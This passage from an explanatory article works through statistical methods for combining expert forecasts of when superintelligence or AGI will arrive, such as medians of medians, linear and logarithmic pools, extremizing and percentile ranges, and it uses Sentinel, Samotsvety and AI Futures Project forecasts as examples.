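Their medians are 2030, 2033 and 2040, so the median of medians is B's, 2033, which is also the year the last column reaches 50%. The 10th percentile works the same way. A reaches 10% before the end of 2028, C at the end of 2028 and B later, so the combined 10th percentile is C's, the end of 2028, when the last column also reaches 10%.

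To prove this for five forecasters, consider any date. The middle of their five probabilities of arrival by that date is at least 50% exactly when at least three forecasters give a probability of 50% or more. A forecaster does so if their own median falls on or before that date. The middle probability therefore first reaches 50% at the third-earliest of the five medians, which is the median of medians.

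Nothing in the proof depends on the number 50% or on there being exactly five people. For any odd number *n* of forecasters, write *F*ᵢ(*t*) for forecaster *i*'s probability of arrival by date *t*, and *q*ᵢ for the first date at which that probability reaches *p*. Each of these statements is then true exactly when the next one is:

1. The middle one of *F*₁(*t*), …, *F*ₙ(*t*) is at least *p*.
2. At least (*n* + 1)/2 of the forecasters have *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p*.
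3. At least (*n* + 1)/2 of the dates *q*ᵢ are on or before *t*.
4. The middle one of *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ is on or before *t*.

The proof also works if some curves level off below *p*, since those forecasters' *q*ᵢ is "never". Hora, Fransen and colleagues showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that the two procedures are equivalent under certain conditions. Taylor and Meng proved a more general version for any odd number of curves in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023).

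An organizer can therefore build the combined curve from whatever percentiles the panel has given, without knowing the rest of anyone's curve. In the AI Futures Project's three August forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC), for example, the middle 10th percentile is January 2027, the middle median is January 2029 and the middle 90th percentile is January 2050. All three dates are Brendan Halstead's, because Halstead was never earlier than both colleagues or later than both. The combined forecast of such a small panel may match one member's forecast.

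The proof also shows that 2031, the headline year for Sentinel's panel, is the earliest year by which a majority of the forecasters think superintelligence is at least as likely as not to have arrived. Averaging the five forecasters' probabilities of arrival by 2031, which is another way to combine forecasts, could give anything from 30% to 70%. The forecaster whose median is 2031 gives 50%, the two with earlier medians could give anything from 50% to 100%, and the two with later medians could give anything from 0% to 50%.

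With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the point halfway between the two middle values, and the equivalence no longer holds. If B leaves the invented panel, the midpoint of the two remaining medians is the end of 2035. But if the organizer averages A's and C's probabilities at each date, using straight lines between the rows of the table, the average reaches 50% about a year earlier, in late 2034.

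The midpoint can also be far from every forecaster's median. Without one of the 2030 forecasters, Sentinel would have four medians, and its headline would be 2034.5, halfway between the middle two, 2031 and 2038. Printing both dates or recruiting a fifth person would be more informative.

### What the number leaves out

A median doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two people might both give 2031, one because they expect superintelligence between 2029 and 2034, and the other because they think it will come by 2031 or probably not at all. They would make very different plans, but either person's median could become Sentinel's headline figure.

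*Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) gives a simple example of the same problem. If a question has only two possible outcomes, coded 0 and 1, someone who gives outcome 1 a 60% chance and someone who gives it 90% both report a median of 1. A group whose members all thought outcome 1 was only slightly more likely than not would therefore report the same medians as a group whose members were all nearly certain of it.

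The paper also works out how much we can safely infer from several experts' medians when the quantity has a known minimum and maximum. It looks for the combining rule whose squared error is closest, in the worst case, to that of an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' information. It assumes that the value of adding an expert doesn't increase as the number of experts grows. With *n* experts, the best rule gives the average of their medians a weight of only 1/*n* and puts the rest on the midpoint of the possible range. With five experts, the midpoint would get 80% of the weight regardless of their medians.

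That rule is unsuitable for superintelligence, whose arrival has no latest possible date, and an ordinary panel is unlikely to be the worst case. But the low weight is a good reason not to infer much from five medians alone. Asking each forecaster for a few more points on their curve takes little effort and removes much of the ambiguity.

The headline also leaves out how far apart the forecasters are. Medians of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2032 would have produced the same 2031. In Sentinel's real panel, three people are within a year of one another and the other two are 7 and 19 years later. The split might be between people who expect AI to speed up its own development and people who don't, but Sentinel didn't publish the forecasters' reasons. If so, 2031 is the larger camp's view, and the smaller camp's forecasts affect it only by being later, no matter by how much.

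A large panel doesn't solve this. Suppose 51 forecasters say 2030 and 50 say 2050. The median of medians is 2030, but if one person switches from 2030 to 2050, it becomes 2050. The mean moves only from 2039.9 to 2040.1, but neither group expects a date near 2040. When the dates fall into two groups, it's better to report each group's size and typical date, and then find out what the groups disagree about.

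### How much five forecasters can establish

Sentinel's figure is an imprecise estimate of what well-informed forecasters in general believed in April, even on the generous assumption that its five forecasters were an independent random sample of them. Each of the five answers would then have an even chance of being above or below the whole group's median, so the chance that all five were on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. The interval from the lowest answer to the highest, 2030 to 2050, therefore has about a 94% chance of containing the group's median. The interval from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, 2030 to 2038, has only a 62.5% chance. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) derives the general formulas for sorted samples that give such intervals.

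More answers would locate the group's median much more precisely. With 59 answers, as in the February survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, the interval from the 22nd answer to the 38th has a better than 95% chance of containing the median. The middle half of the answers in that survey lay between 2031 and 2036, so the interval is at most five years wide.

Sentinel's forecasters were not a random sample, though. They work together, and their estimate appeared beside a summary of the AI Futures Project's new dates, which may have influenced all of them. We can therefore probably conclude less from their five answers than the calculation suggests. The interval also describes only what forecasters believe, and even a thousand forecasters who agreed on 2031 could all be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive.

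### When to use it

The median of medians suits a small panel that gives quick, rough answers, as Sentinel's does every week. If one of five forecasters types 2500 instead of 2050, the mean jumps by 90 years but the median doesn't change. If every forecaster's date is off by up to a year because they thought in whole years, the median is off by at most a year. The median also lets an organizer include a forecaster who says "never" without inventing a date for them.

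People may also find a median easier to estimate than a mean. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which participants who looked at highly skewed samples estimated the median fairly accurately but placed the mean too close to the median. Arrival curves are also usually skewed, so asking for a mean date would probably produce worse answers, even from forecasters who are certain that superintelligence will arrive.

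Some evidence comes from forecasts with known outcomes. Taylor and Meng compared ways of combining many teams' weekly forecasts of Covid deaths in the United States, both nationally and for each state and the District of Columbia. Taking the median was 1.9% more accurate overall than averaging the teams' probabilities. Averaging their percentiles, which is like averaging forecasters' dates, was 5% less accurate than averaging probabilities. For the national totals alone, however, averaging percentiles was more accurate than taking the median. The differences are modest, and the organizers of the Covid forecasts had already removed clearly unrealistic entries, which probably reduced the median's advantage.

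In a theoretical analysis, Hora and colleagues found that the median curve is better calibrated than an average of probabilities if the forecasters are independent and each is well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Forecasters of superintelligence aren't independent, and nobody can yet check their calibration on this question, so the main reason to use the median for them is that extreme answers have little effect on it.

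The median is a poor choice when the extreme answers matter most. Someone deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence by 2028 needs to know how likely the forecasters think that is, and a median of 2031 is compatible with almost any probability below 50%. The median is also a poor choice when there is a wide gap near the middle of the forecasters' answers, because one person's change of mind can move it by years.

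For a panel of five, the best safeguard is to print all five medians. Sentinel's original error would then have been obvious, because 2039 isn't the middle of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. Readers could also have asked about the missing 2028 immediately. A larger panel can print a chart of the answers, or at least the range of dates that covers the middle half of them.

Sentinel could have given the full statement in one sentence: "In April 2026, five forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe; the middle date is 2031."

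## Other ways to combine forecasts

An organizer who asks each forecaster for several points on their arrival curve, not just a median date, can combine the whole curves. Statisticians have proposed many ways to do this. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the theory for groups that want a shared belief and for outsiders who want to use experts' opinions. The best method depends mainly on why the forecasters disagree and how much of their evidence they share.

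The forecasting group Samotsvety has published enough numbers to illustrate most of the methods. In January 2023, eight forecasters estimated when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the AI from a very knowledgeable person who can consult experts. The forecasts are nearly four years old and concern AGI rather than superintelligence, so they serve here only as example data.

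| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

The median of these eight medians is 2038.

### Averaging the probabilities

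The linear pool is the average of the forecasters' probabilities at each date:

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*t*)

The weights *w* add up to 1, and an organizer with no reason to favor any forecaster makes them equal. For the eight forecasters, the pool gives a probability of 30.5% by 2030, 62.5% by 2050 and 80.8% by 2100.

To find the pool's median, the organizer has to estimate its probabilities for the years between 2030 and 2050. If the organizer draws each forecaster's line through their own median and then averages the lines, the pool is at 49.3% in 2040 and 50.6% in 2041. Its median is between those years, two or three years later than the median of medians, because the low probabilities from F8 and F9 pull the average down. A single straight line from the pool's 30.5% in 2030 to its 62.5% in 2050 rises 1.6 points a year and reaches 50% in 2042, but it ignores the last column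 of the table, where six of the eight forecasters reach 50% by 2039.

The linear pool is guaranteed to have a smaller squared error than its forecasters have on average. The squared error of a forecast for 2030 is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 for arrival, 0 for none). Whatever the outcome, the gap between the pool's error and the average error equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities, which is only about 0.005 here because the eight forecasters largely agree. The best forecaster may still have a smaller error than the pool. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends results on squared error to a family of scores that includes scores for whole curves.

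The pool usually has wider tails than a typical forecaster's curve because it includes the disagreement between forecasters as well as each person's own uncertainty. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula for equal or unequal weights. With equal weights, it is:

variance of the pool = average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means

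If two forecasters' curves are normal distributions centered on 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, their equally weighted pool has a variance of 25 + 100, or a standard deviation of about 11 years. Each forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles are about 13 years apart, while the pool's are about 28 years apart, at roughly 2036 and 2064.

The extra width of the averaged curve is correct if one of the two forecasters is right and nobody can tell which, but it is too much if both are well calibrated. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, a 2025 paper on weather events, cites a proof that pooling two calibrated forecasts produces a curve that is too spread out. Howerton and colleagues point out that the pool can be better calibrated than its members when they are overconfident, because the extra width offsets their overconfidence.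 Statisticians have also designed pools that reshape the averaged curve, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) lists some of them. But an organizer needs past forecasts and outcomes to know how much to reshape the curve.

### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts also averages probabilities, but its survey respondents give only three points each, and half of them answer in years instead of probabilities. It therefore turns each person's three points into a full curve before averaging.

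*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the method used in AI Impacts' first survey and kept in later ones. The method fits a gamma distribution, which is a right-skewed curve, to each respondent's three points by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's. It then averages all the fitted curves at each date to produce the survey's result.

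A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's answers but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve often matches two answers closely and misses the 10% or 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error counts that miss no more heavily than a miss from 50% to 60%, although it cuts the remaining probability from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski recommends either a logarithmic measure of error, which penalizes such misses much more heavily, or curves flexible enough to pass through all three points.

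*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a different survey of AI researchers and the public. Its analysts had planned to use gamma curves but dropped them for this reason and tried several more flexible kinds of curve in turn.

Even a curve that fits well can add beliefs that the respondent never expressed. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a milestone arrives within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50. A gamma curve through both points gives a 0.5% chance that it takes more than 100 years, while a lognormal curve, another common right-skewed shape, gives 1.2%. The chance that it takes more than 200 years is less than 1 in 100,000 under the gamma and about 1 in 1,600 under the lognormal. Both curves also approach 100% over time, so neither can represent someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive.

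The choice of curve matters much less for the survey as a whole. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with several other families, the averaged curve hardly moved, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Choosing between the average and the median of the probabilities mattered far more. On every milestone that Adamczewski examined, the median curve started later than the average curve and finished earlier. For the automation of all occupations, the average curve reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a substantial minority of respondents gave low probabilities even for distant dates. The late percentiles of such a survey therefore mostly reflect the views of its most sceptical respondents.

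### Averaging the dates

An organizer can instead average the forecasters' dates at each percentile. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the date by which forecaster *i* gives a probability of *p*, the combined date is

*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*p*)

Samotsvety's averages across the eight forecasters are 2026 for the 10th percentile, 2041 for the median and 2164 for the 90th percentile. The last average includes only six forecasters because the other two had no 90th-percentile date.

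*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this method gives the same mean as the linear pool but always a narrower curve. The method also preserves the shape of the forecasters' curves if they all come from certain families, including the normal. For example, averaging the dates of the two forecasters centered on 2040 and 2060 gives a normal curve centered on 2050, still with a standard deviation of 5 years.

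That curve gives a 68% chance of arrival between 2045 and 2055, although each forecaster gives those years only 16%. If the forecasters disagree because one expects AI to speed up its own development and the other doesn't, both have good reasons to think the middle dates unlikely, and averaging their dates discards those reasons. Howerton and colleagues recommend averaging dates if everyone is estimating the same distribution and their differences are random errors, and using the linear pool if each person is describing a different possible future.

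A more basic problem with averaging dates for superintelligence is that one very late answer can move the mean by decades, and a single "never" makes it impossible to calculate. In the linear pool, one person can change the probability by no more than their weight. Even by giving 0% instead of 44%, F9 could lower the pooled probability of arrival by 2050 only from 62.5% to 57%.

### Averaging the odds

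Samotsvety also combined the eight probabilities with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The organizer takes the geometric mean of the *n* forecasters' odds and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The forecasters' odds of arrival by 2030 range from 0.25 to 0.67, with a geometric mean of 0.429. The pooled probability is therefore 0.429/1.429, or 30.0%, compared with 30.5% for the linear pool. The same calculation gives 63.0% by 2050 and 82.5% by 2100.

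The two methods differ more when some probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. In another exercise, six Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The average is 17.3%, but the geometric mean of odds is 9.7%. The geometric mean depends on the ratios between odds, so going from 2% to 1%, which halves the odds, lowers it as much as going from 33% to 20%.

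A forecaster who gives 1% may know something that justifies such confidence, but the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, barely reflects it. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an advantage if the very low forecast is well founded, but a serious fault if it is overconfident.

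*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average, using the example of two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the rules of probability give 5.5%, which is the simple average. The geometric mean gives 3.2%, which has no such justification.

The best theoretical argument for taking the geometric mean of odds is that the result is the same whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose two forecasters give superintelligence a 20% and an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and both think a new result is three times as likely if superintelligence will arrive by then as if it won't. The geometric mean of their odds is 1, or 50%, and tripling it gives 75%. If each forecaster updates before pooling, their odds become 0.75 and 12, whose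 geometric mean is 3, or 75%. A simple average of their probabilities gives 75% if they pool first but 68% if they update first.

Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain conditions, only the logarithmic pool gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. For each possible outcome, this method raises each forecaster's probability to the power of that forecaster's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 100% across all outcomes. With two outcomes and equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

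An arrival curve has more than two outcomes, and the logarithmic pool can then give a surprising answer:

| Superintelligence arrives | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 22% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 40% | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| Later or never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

Forecasters A and B both give a 50% chance of arrival by 2040, but they disagree about the timing before then, so the logarithmic pool gives 44%. If the organizer pooled only the odds of arrival by 2040, without splitting the time before then into two periods, it would give 50%. The linear pool gives 50% however finely the organizer divides time. Anyone who publishes a geometric mean for a date should say whether they pooled the odds for that date or the whole curve.

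A more practical difficulty with the geometric mean of odds is that a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, unless somebody else answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined. Many AI Impacts respondents gave one or the other, so Adamczewski couldn't use the method. Replacing extreme answers with, say, 1% and 99% avoids the problem, but the result then depends heavily on which limits the organizer picks. On AI Impacts' data, the simple average behaved roughly like a geometric mean of odds with answers below about 10% raised to that limit and answers above about 90% lowered to that one.

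### Extremizing

When several forecasters independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement can justify more confidence than any of them has alone. Extremizing accounts for this by adjusting the pooled probability, usually away from 50%.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains when the adjustment is justified. In a simple case based on its model, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and they start with no idea whether defaults are rare or common. Each sees the records of two different past borrowers, and all four defaulted. Bayes' rule leads each expert to say 3/4. Someone who had seen all four records would say 5/6, so the average of 3/4 is too cautious because it counts the experts' initial ignorance twice.

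If both experts had seen the same two records, 3/4 would be exactly right. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces the need for extremizing and can even make it best to move the average in the opposite direction. Satopää and Ungar prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) that averaging differing forecasts never makes the best use of the forecasters' information, and they extend the argument from probabilities to quantities such as dates. But we can know that a correction would help without knowing how large it should be.

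A common version raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the eight AGI forecasts change as follows:

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 30.5% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 2038 |
| Linear pool | 30.5% | 62.5% | 80.8% | 2040–41 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30.0% | 63.0% | 82.5% | 2040–41 |
| Geometric mean, extremized | 22.0% | 69.0% | 91.1% | 2040–41 |

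Extremizing doesn't change the median date, because odds of 1 stay at 1, but it makes the curve steeper on both sides. It lowers the chance of an early arrival by 8 percentage points and halves the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by 2100. The other three methods give nearly the same results, so for these forecasters extremizing matters much more than the choice of average.

Moving the probability away from 50% may also be the wrong direction. Averaging gives too much weight to the probability the experts shared before they looked at any evidence, and that probability may be far from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

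Suppose the eight forecasters would have given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 before considering any evidence. Extremizing their pooled 30% away from that 10%, by raising the change in odds to the same power of 1.5, increases it to 46% instead of lowering it to 22%. Weather records provide the starting point for rain forecasts, but nobody knows what it should be for superintelligence, so an organizer can't tell whether extremizing should make an early arrival more or less likely.

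Song and colleagues give an example in which no formula for combining forecasts can help. Two experts each see the result of a separate coin toss, and the event happens exactly when the tosses differ. Each expert says 50%, but they could work out the answer by telling each other what they saw. The paper proves that, without assumptions about how the experts' information overlaps, no rule for combining their medians or intervals can guarantee a better worst-case result than always guessing the middle of the possible range.

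### Weighting by track record

An organizer can give more weight to forecasters who have been right before, by changing the weights *w* in any of the averages.

Moderate changes in the eight forecasters' weights have modest effects. If F8 and F9 had the best records and each received double weight, the linear pool would give a probability of 59.4% by 2050 instead of 62.5%, and its median would move to about 2043. Doubling the weights of F1 and F5 instead would raise the probability by 2050 to 64.8%.

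Forecasters need long track records to justify giving them unequal weights. Suppose one forecaster's true average squared error is 0.01 lower than another's, and the difference between their squared errors on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. It takes about 400 resolved questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors. With fewer questions, the organizer may be rewarding luck. Howerton and colleagues report that equal weights do surprisingly well in many fields.

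The relevance of a forecaster's track record also matters. Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Doing well on those questions is some evidence of good judgment, but it doesn't show whether someone understands how automated research would lead to superintelligence.

The passage of time provides a little directly relevant evidence. Suppose A gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and 80% by 2035, while B gives 10% and 20%. A linear pool with equal weights gives 35% and 50%. If 2030 ends without superintelligence, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 31% for A and 69% for B, because A had given that outcome a 40% chance and B had given it 90%. A's forecast for arrival by 2035 is now 50% and B's is 11%, and the new weights combine these into 23%. Averaging the two updated forecasts equally would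 give 31%, but would ignore that B's forecast had done better.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Averaging odds and extremizing have both done well on short-term questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared methods using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate, and even without extremizing, the geometric mean was more accurate than the average and the median.

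Results from 899 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus are similar. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better:

| Method | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method more than switching from the average to the geometric mean did. This suggests that a panel on superintelligence should ask its members to update their forecasts before pooling them, especially after a year like 2026.

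The extremized results look better than an organizer could have expected in advance, because they use the powers, about 1.5, that turned out to fit these questions best. On most of the same questions, a power of 2.5 gave a worse logarithmic score than not extremizing. This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The best power can also change as forecasters improve, because a crowd that is no longer underconfident doesn't need the correction.

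The evidence on averaging dates or other quantities at each percentile is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found support for this method in professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested it on 49 studies of expert judgment and found that it gave the most precise forecasts but reduced their statistical accuracy. A standard test at the 5% level would reject the averaged forecast as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, compared with the two or three expected if the forecasts were accurate. Taylor and Meng's Covid results also favored averaging probabilities overall.

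These tests may be a poor guide to superintelligence. With hundreds of questions, an organizer can measure how underconfident the crowd is and correct for it, but superintelligence will arrive at most once, so nobody can tune a method on it beforehand. Superintelligence also has no known base rate. About 36% of the 899 Metaculus questions resolved "yes", and extremizing away from that figure worked better than extremizing away from 50%.

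Forecasters of superintelligence also share more of their evidence than geopolitical forecasters do. On a geopolitical question, one person may read the local press while another studies past elections. In November 2026, nearly all forecasters of superintelligence had read the same METR assessment, so extremizing their pooled forecast would enlarge any error they took from it.

Finally, a forecast that assumes no slowdown may never be tested. If governments slow development in 2028, nobody will find out when superintelligence would have arrived otherwise. Howerton and colleagues face the same problem with epidemic projections that assume a particular policy, so they choose a method for combining projections based on what the forecasters' disagreement means instead of on past accuracy.

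The linear pool is the best default for superintelligence because it keeps competing possibilities in the combined curve. Much of the disagreement is about whether software alone can sustain acceleration or whether progress will have to wait for chips and outside data. The pool's curve may be too wide if the forecasters are well calibrated, but nobody has shown that they are. An organizer who still wants to extremize the result should also publish the plain average, along with the power and starting probability used.

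## Percentile ranges and the probability of "never"

In April 2026, Sentinel published two ranges for the arrival of superintelligence, both from the same forecasters answering the same question. The narrower range, 2028 to 2050, covers their median dates. The wider one runs from the earliest 10th percentile that any of them gave, in 2027 (October, according to Sentinel's reply to a reader), to the latest 90th percentile, which was "never".

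### Kinds of range

In a range of medians such as "2028 to 2050", the forecaster whose median is 2050 thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence arrives later or not at all. Many readers would misread the range as meaning that it will almost certainly arrive between those years.

The three invented forecasters whose medians were 2030, 2033 and 2040 show how much the different kinds of range can differ. Suppose A and B each give superintelligence a 95% chance of ever arriving, and C gives it 70%.

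| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2030 | 2055 |
| B | 2029 | 2033 | 2060 |
| C | 2028 | 2040 | never |

An organizer could publish any of these ranges for the panel:

| Range | Result |
|---|---|
| Earliest median to latest median | 2030 to 2040 |
| B's own 10th to 90th percentile | 2029 to 2060 |
| Middle 10th percentile to middle 90th percentile | 2028 to 2060 |
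| 10th to 90th percentile of the linear pool | 2028 to never |
| Earliest 10th percentile to latest 90th percentile | 2027 to never |

The range of medians measures only how much the forecasters disagree. If all three had a median of 2033, the range would shrink to a single year, although each forecaster's own uncertainty might still span decades.

One forecaster sets each end of the outer envelope, the range in the last row. Adding forecasters can widen it but never narrow it, so a panel of fifty will usually have a wider envelope than a panel of five, even if the fifty know more. The envelope also usually covers more than 80% of the pooled probability. For example, in October 2027 the earliest of Sentinel's five forecasters reaches 10% and the other four are at 10% or below, so the average is between 2% and 10%.

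The linear pool has no 90th percentile here because the forecasters' probabilities that superintelligence ever arrives (95%, 95% and 70%) average less than 87%. The median of their individual 90th percentiles is still 2060, because two of the three forecasters have a 90th-percentile date. Both methods are reasonable, so an organizer who publishes an "80% range" for a panel has to say which one produced it.

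*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a panel's arrival forecasts split the same way, with every member's curve normal and equally wide and the members' medians also normally distributed, the pooled 80% range would be about 1.4 times as wide as one member's. The factor for superintelligence could be quite different, because the paper's figure covers all of the panel's questions and arrival curves are usually skewed.

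Labels can add to the confusion. Samotsvety gave an average median date for AGI of 2041, with an "80% CI" (confidence interval) of 2030 to 2053. It calculated this interval from the standard deviation of the eight forecasters' medians, so the interval describes where forecasters' medians tend to fall, not an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in those years. The method also assumes a normal curve, which fits late percentiles poorly. For the 90th percentile, the 95% interval starts in 2008, fifteen years before the group made its forecasts.

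### A single forecaster's long tail

One person's range can be wider than a panel's range of medians. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses Daniel Kokotajlo as an example because Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI to advance quickly. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own 80% range, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, ran from 3 to 100 years.

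The ranges for superintelligence were wider still. A reader's comment under Ord's essay gives the 10th and 90th percentiles from the AI Futures Project's January forecasts as 2027 and 2195 for Kokotajlo, a range of 168 years, and 2028 and 2165 for Eli Lifland, a range of 137 years. The middle half of the medians in the February survey at the Summit on Existential Security spanned only five years, but each respondent could still have had a range as wide as Kokotajlo's.

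Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about four years earlier than Lifland's, but his 90th percentile was 30 years later. The 90th percentile depends on how a forecaster thinks about worlds in which AI has fallen short of expectations for decades, so a later one doesn't show that a forecaster is more sceptical overall.

Small changes in the yearly chance of arrival after 2100 can move the 90th percentile a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by 2100, and a 0.4% chance that it will arrive in each later year if it hasn't already. The 90th percentile is then about 2201. A yearly chance of 0.8% would make it about 2151, and 0.2% would make it about 2303. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these rates, and all three tails would look like zero on a chart of the probability for each year.

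Forecasters may also choose the tails of their distributions quickly. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo widened the model's forecast in both directions to allow for "say, still 6%" that there would be no AGI in 2050. In the distribution that Ord describes, at least 10% of the probability for TED-AI lies after 2050. The two figures may refer to slightly different milestones, but if they refer to the same one, the chance of arrival after 2050 rose from about 6% to at least 10% while the median stayed about the same.

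The 90th percentile is also sensitive in the Automated Coder (AC) forecasts. In the August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's chance of an AC by January 2035 by about ten percentage points and moved its 90th percentile about 15 years later. Between the December and August forecasts, Lifland's 90th percentile moved from 2085 to October 2070, while the median moved by only two and a half years.

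Ord considers an 80% range a decent way to express which dates someone finds credible. The range works well at the early end, where a year or two matters and forecasters have some evidence. At the late end, the 25th to 75th percentile range is usually a better summary, because it depends less on a tail that the forecaster may have drawn by eye.

### Percentiles that have no date

If a forecaster gives superintelligence a probability *q* of ever arriving, the percentiles above *q* have no date. A forecaster who gives "never" more than 10% therefore has no date for the 90th percentile, so their 80% range has no upper end.

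An organizer combining the panel's dates has to do something with these missing answers. Samotsvety's 90th percentiles for AGI are a useful test case. Six of the eight forecasters gave 2075, 2088, 2120, 2200, 2250 and 2250, and the other two wrote "N/A". The table shows what happens to the panel's result:

| Treatment of the two missing answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2160 | 2164 |
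| Replace them with 2300 | 2225 | 2198 |
| Replace them with 3000 | 2225 | 2373 |
| Rank them after every date | 2225 | none |

Samotsvety dropped the answers of two forecasters who thought there was no year by which AGI would be 90% likely, and published the mean of the rest, 2164. This treats the two as if they had skipped the question, though they had answered it. In an extreme case, if eight members of a panel of nine say "never" and one says 2060, dropping the eight leaves 2060 as the panel's forecast.

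Capping the answers at a far year keeps everyone in the sample, but the mean then depends on a year that the organizer made up. The cap doesn't affect the median if it is later than every real date. A cap of 2200 would change the median from 2225 to 2200, because two forecasters had given later dates. AI Impacts avoided cutting off real dates by entering "never" as 100 million years. If Samotsvety had done the same and taken the mean, its 90th percentile would have been about the year 25 million.

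When an organizer takes a median of forecasts, as in a median of medians, it is best to rank "never" after every date. If the number of forecasters is even, the median can fall between a date and "never", as it does when four of eight answers are "never". The organizer should then print both middle answers.

Sentinel published only the latest of its five forecasters' 90th percentiles, which was "never", so readers know that at least one forecaster had no date for that percentile. The median 90th percentile would still be a year if one or two forecasters had no date, but it would be "never" if three or more had none. The envelope would end at "never" in either case, so readers can't use it to tell how many forecasters had no date.

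### Asking whether before asking when

The organizer can prevent missing dates by asking how likely the event is, and then when it would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the eighth wave of its LEAP panel, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

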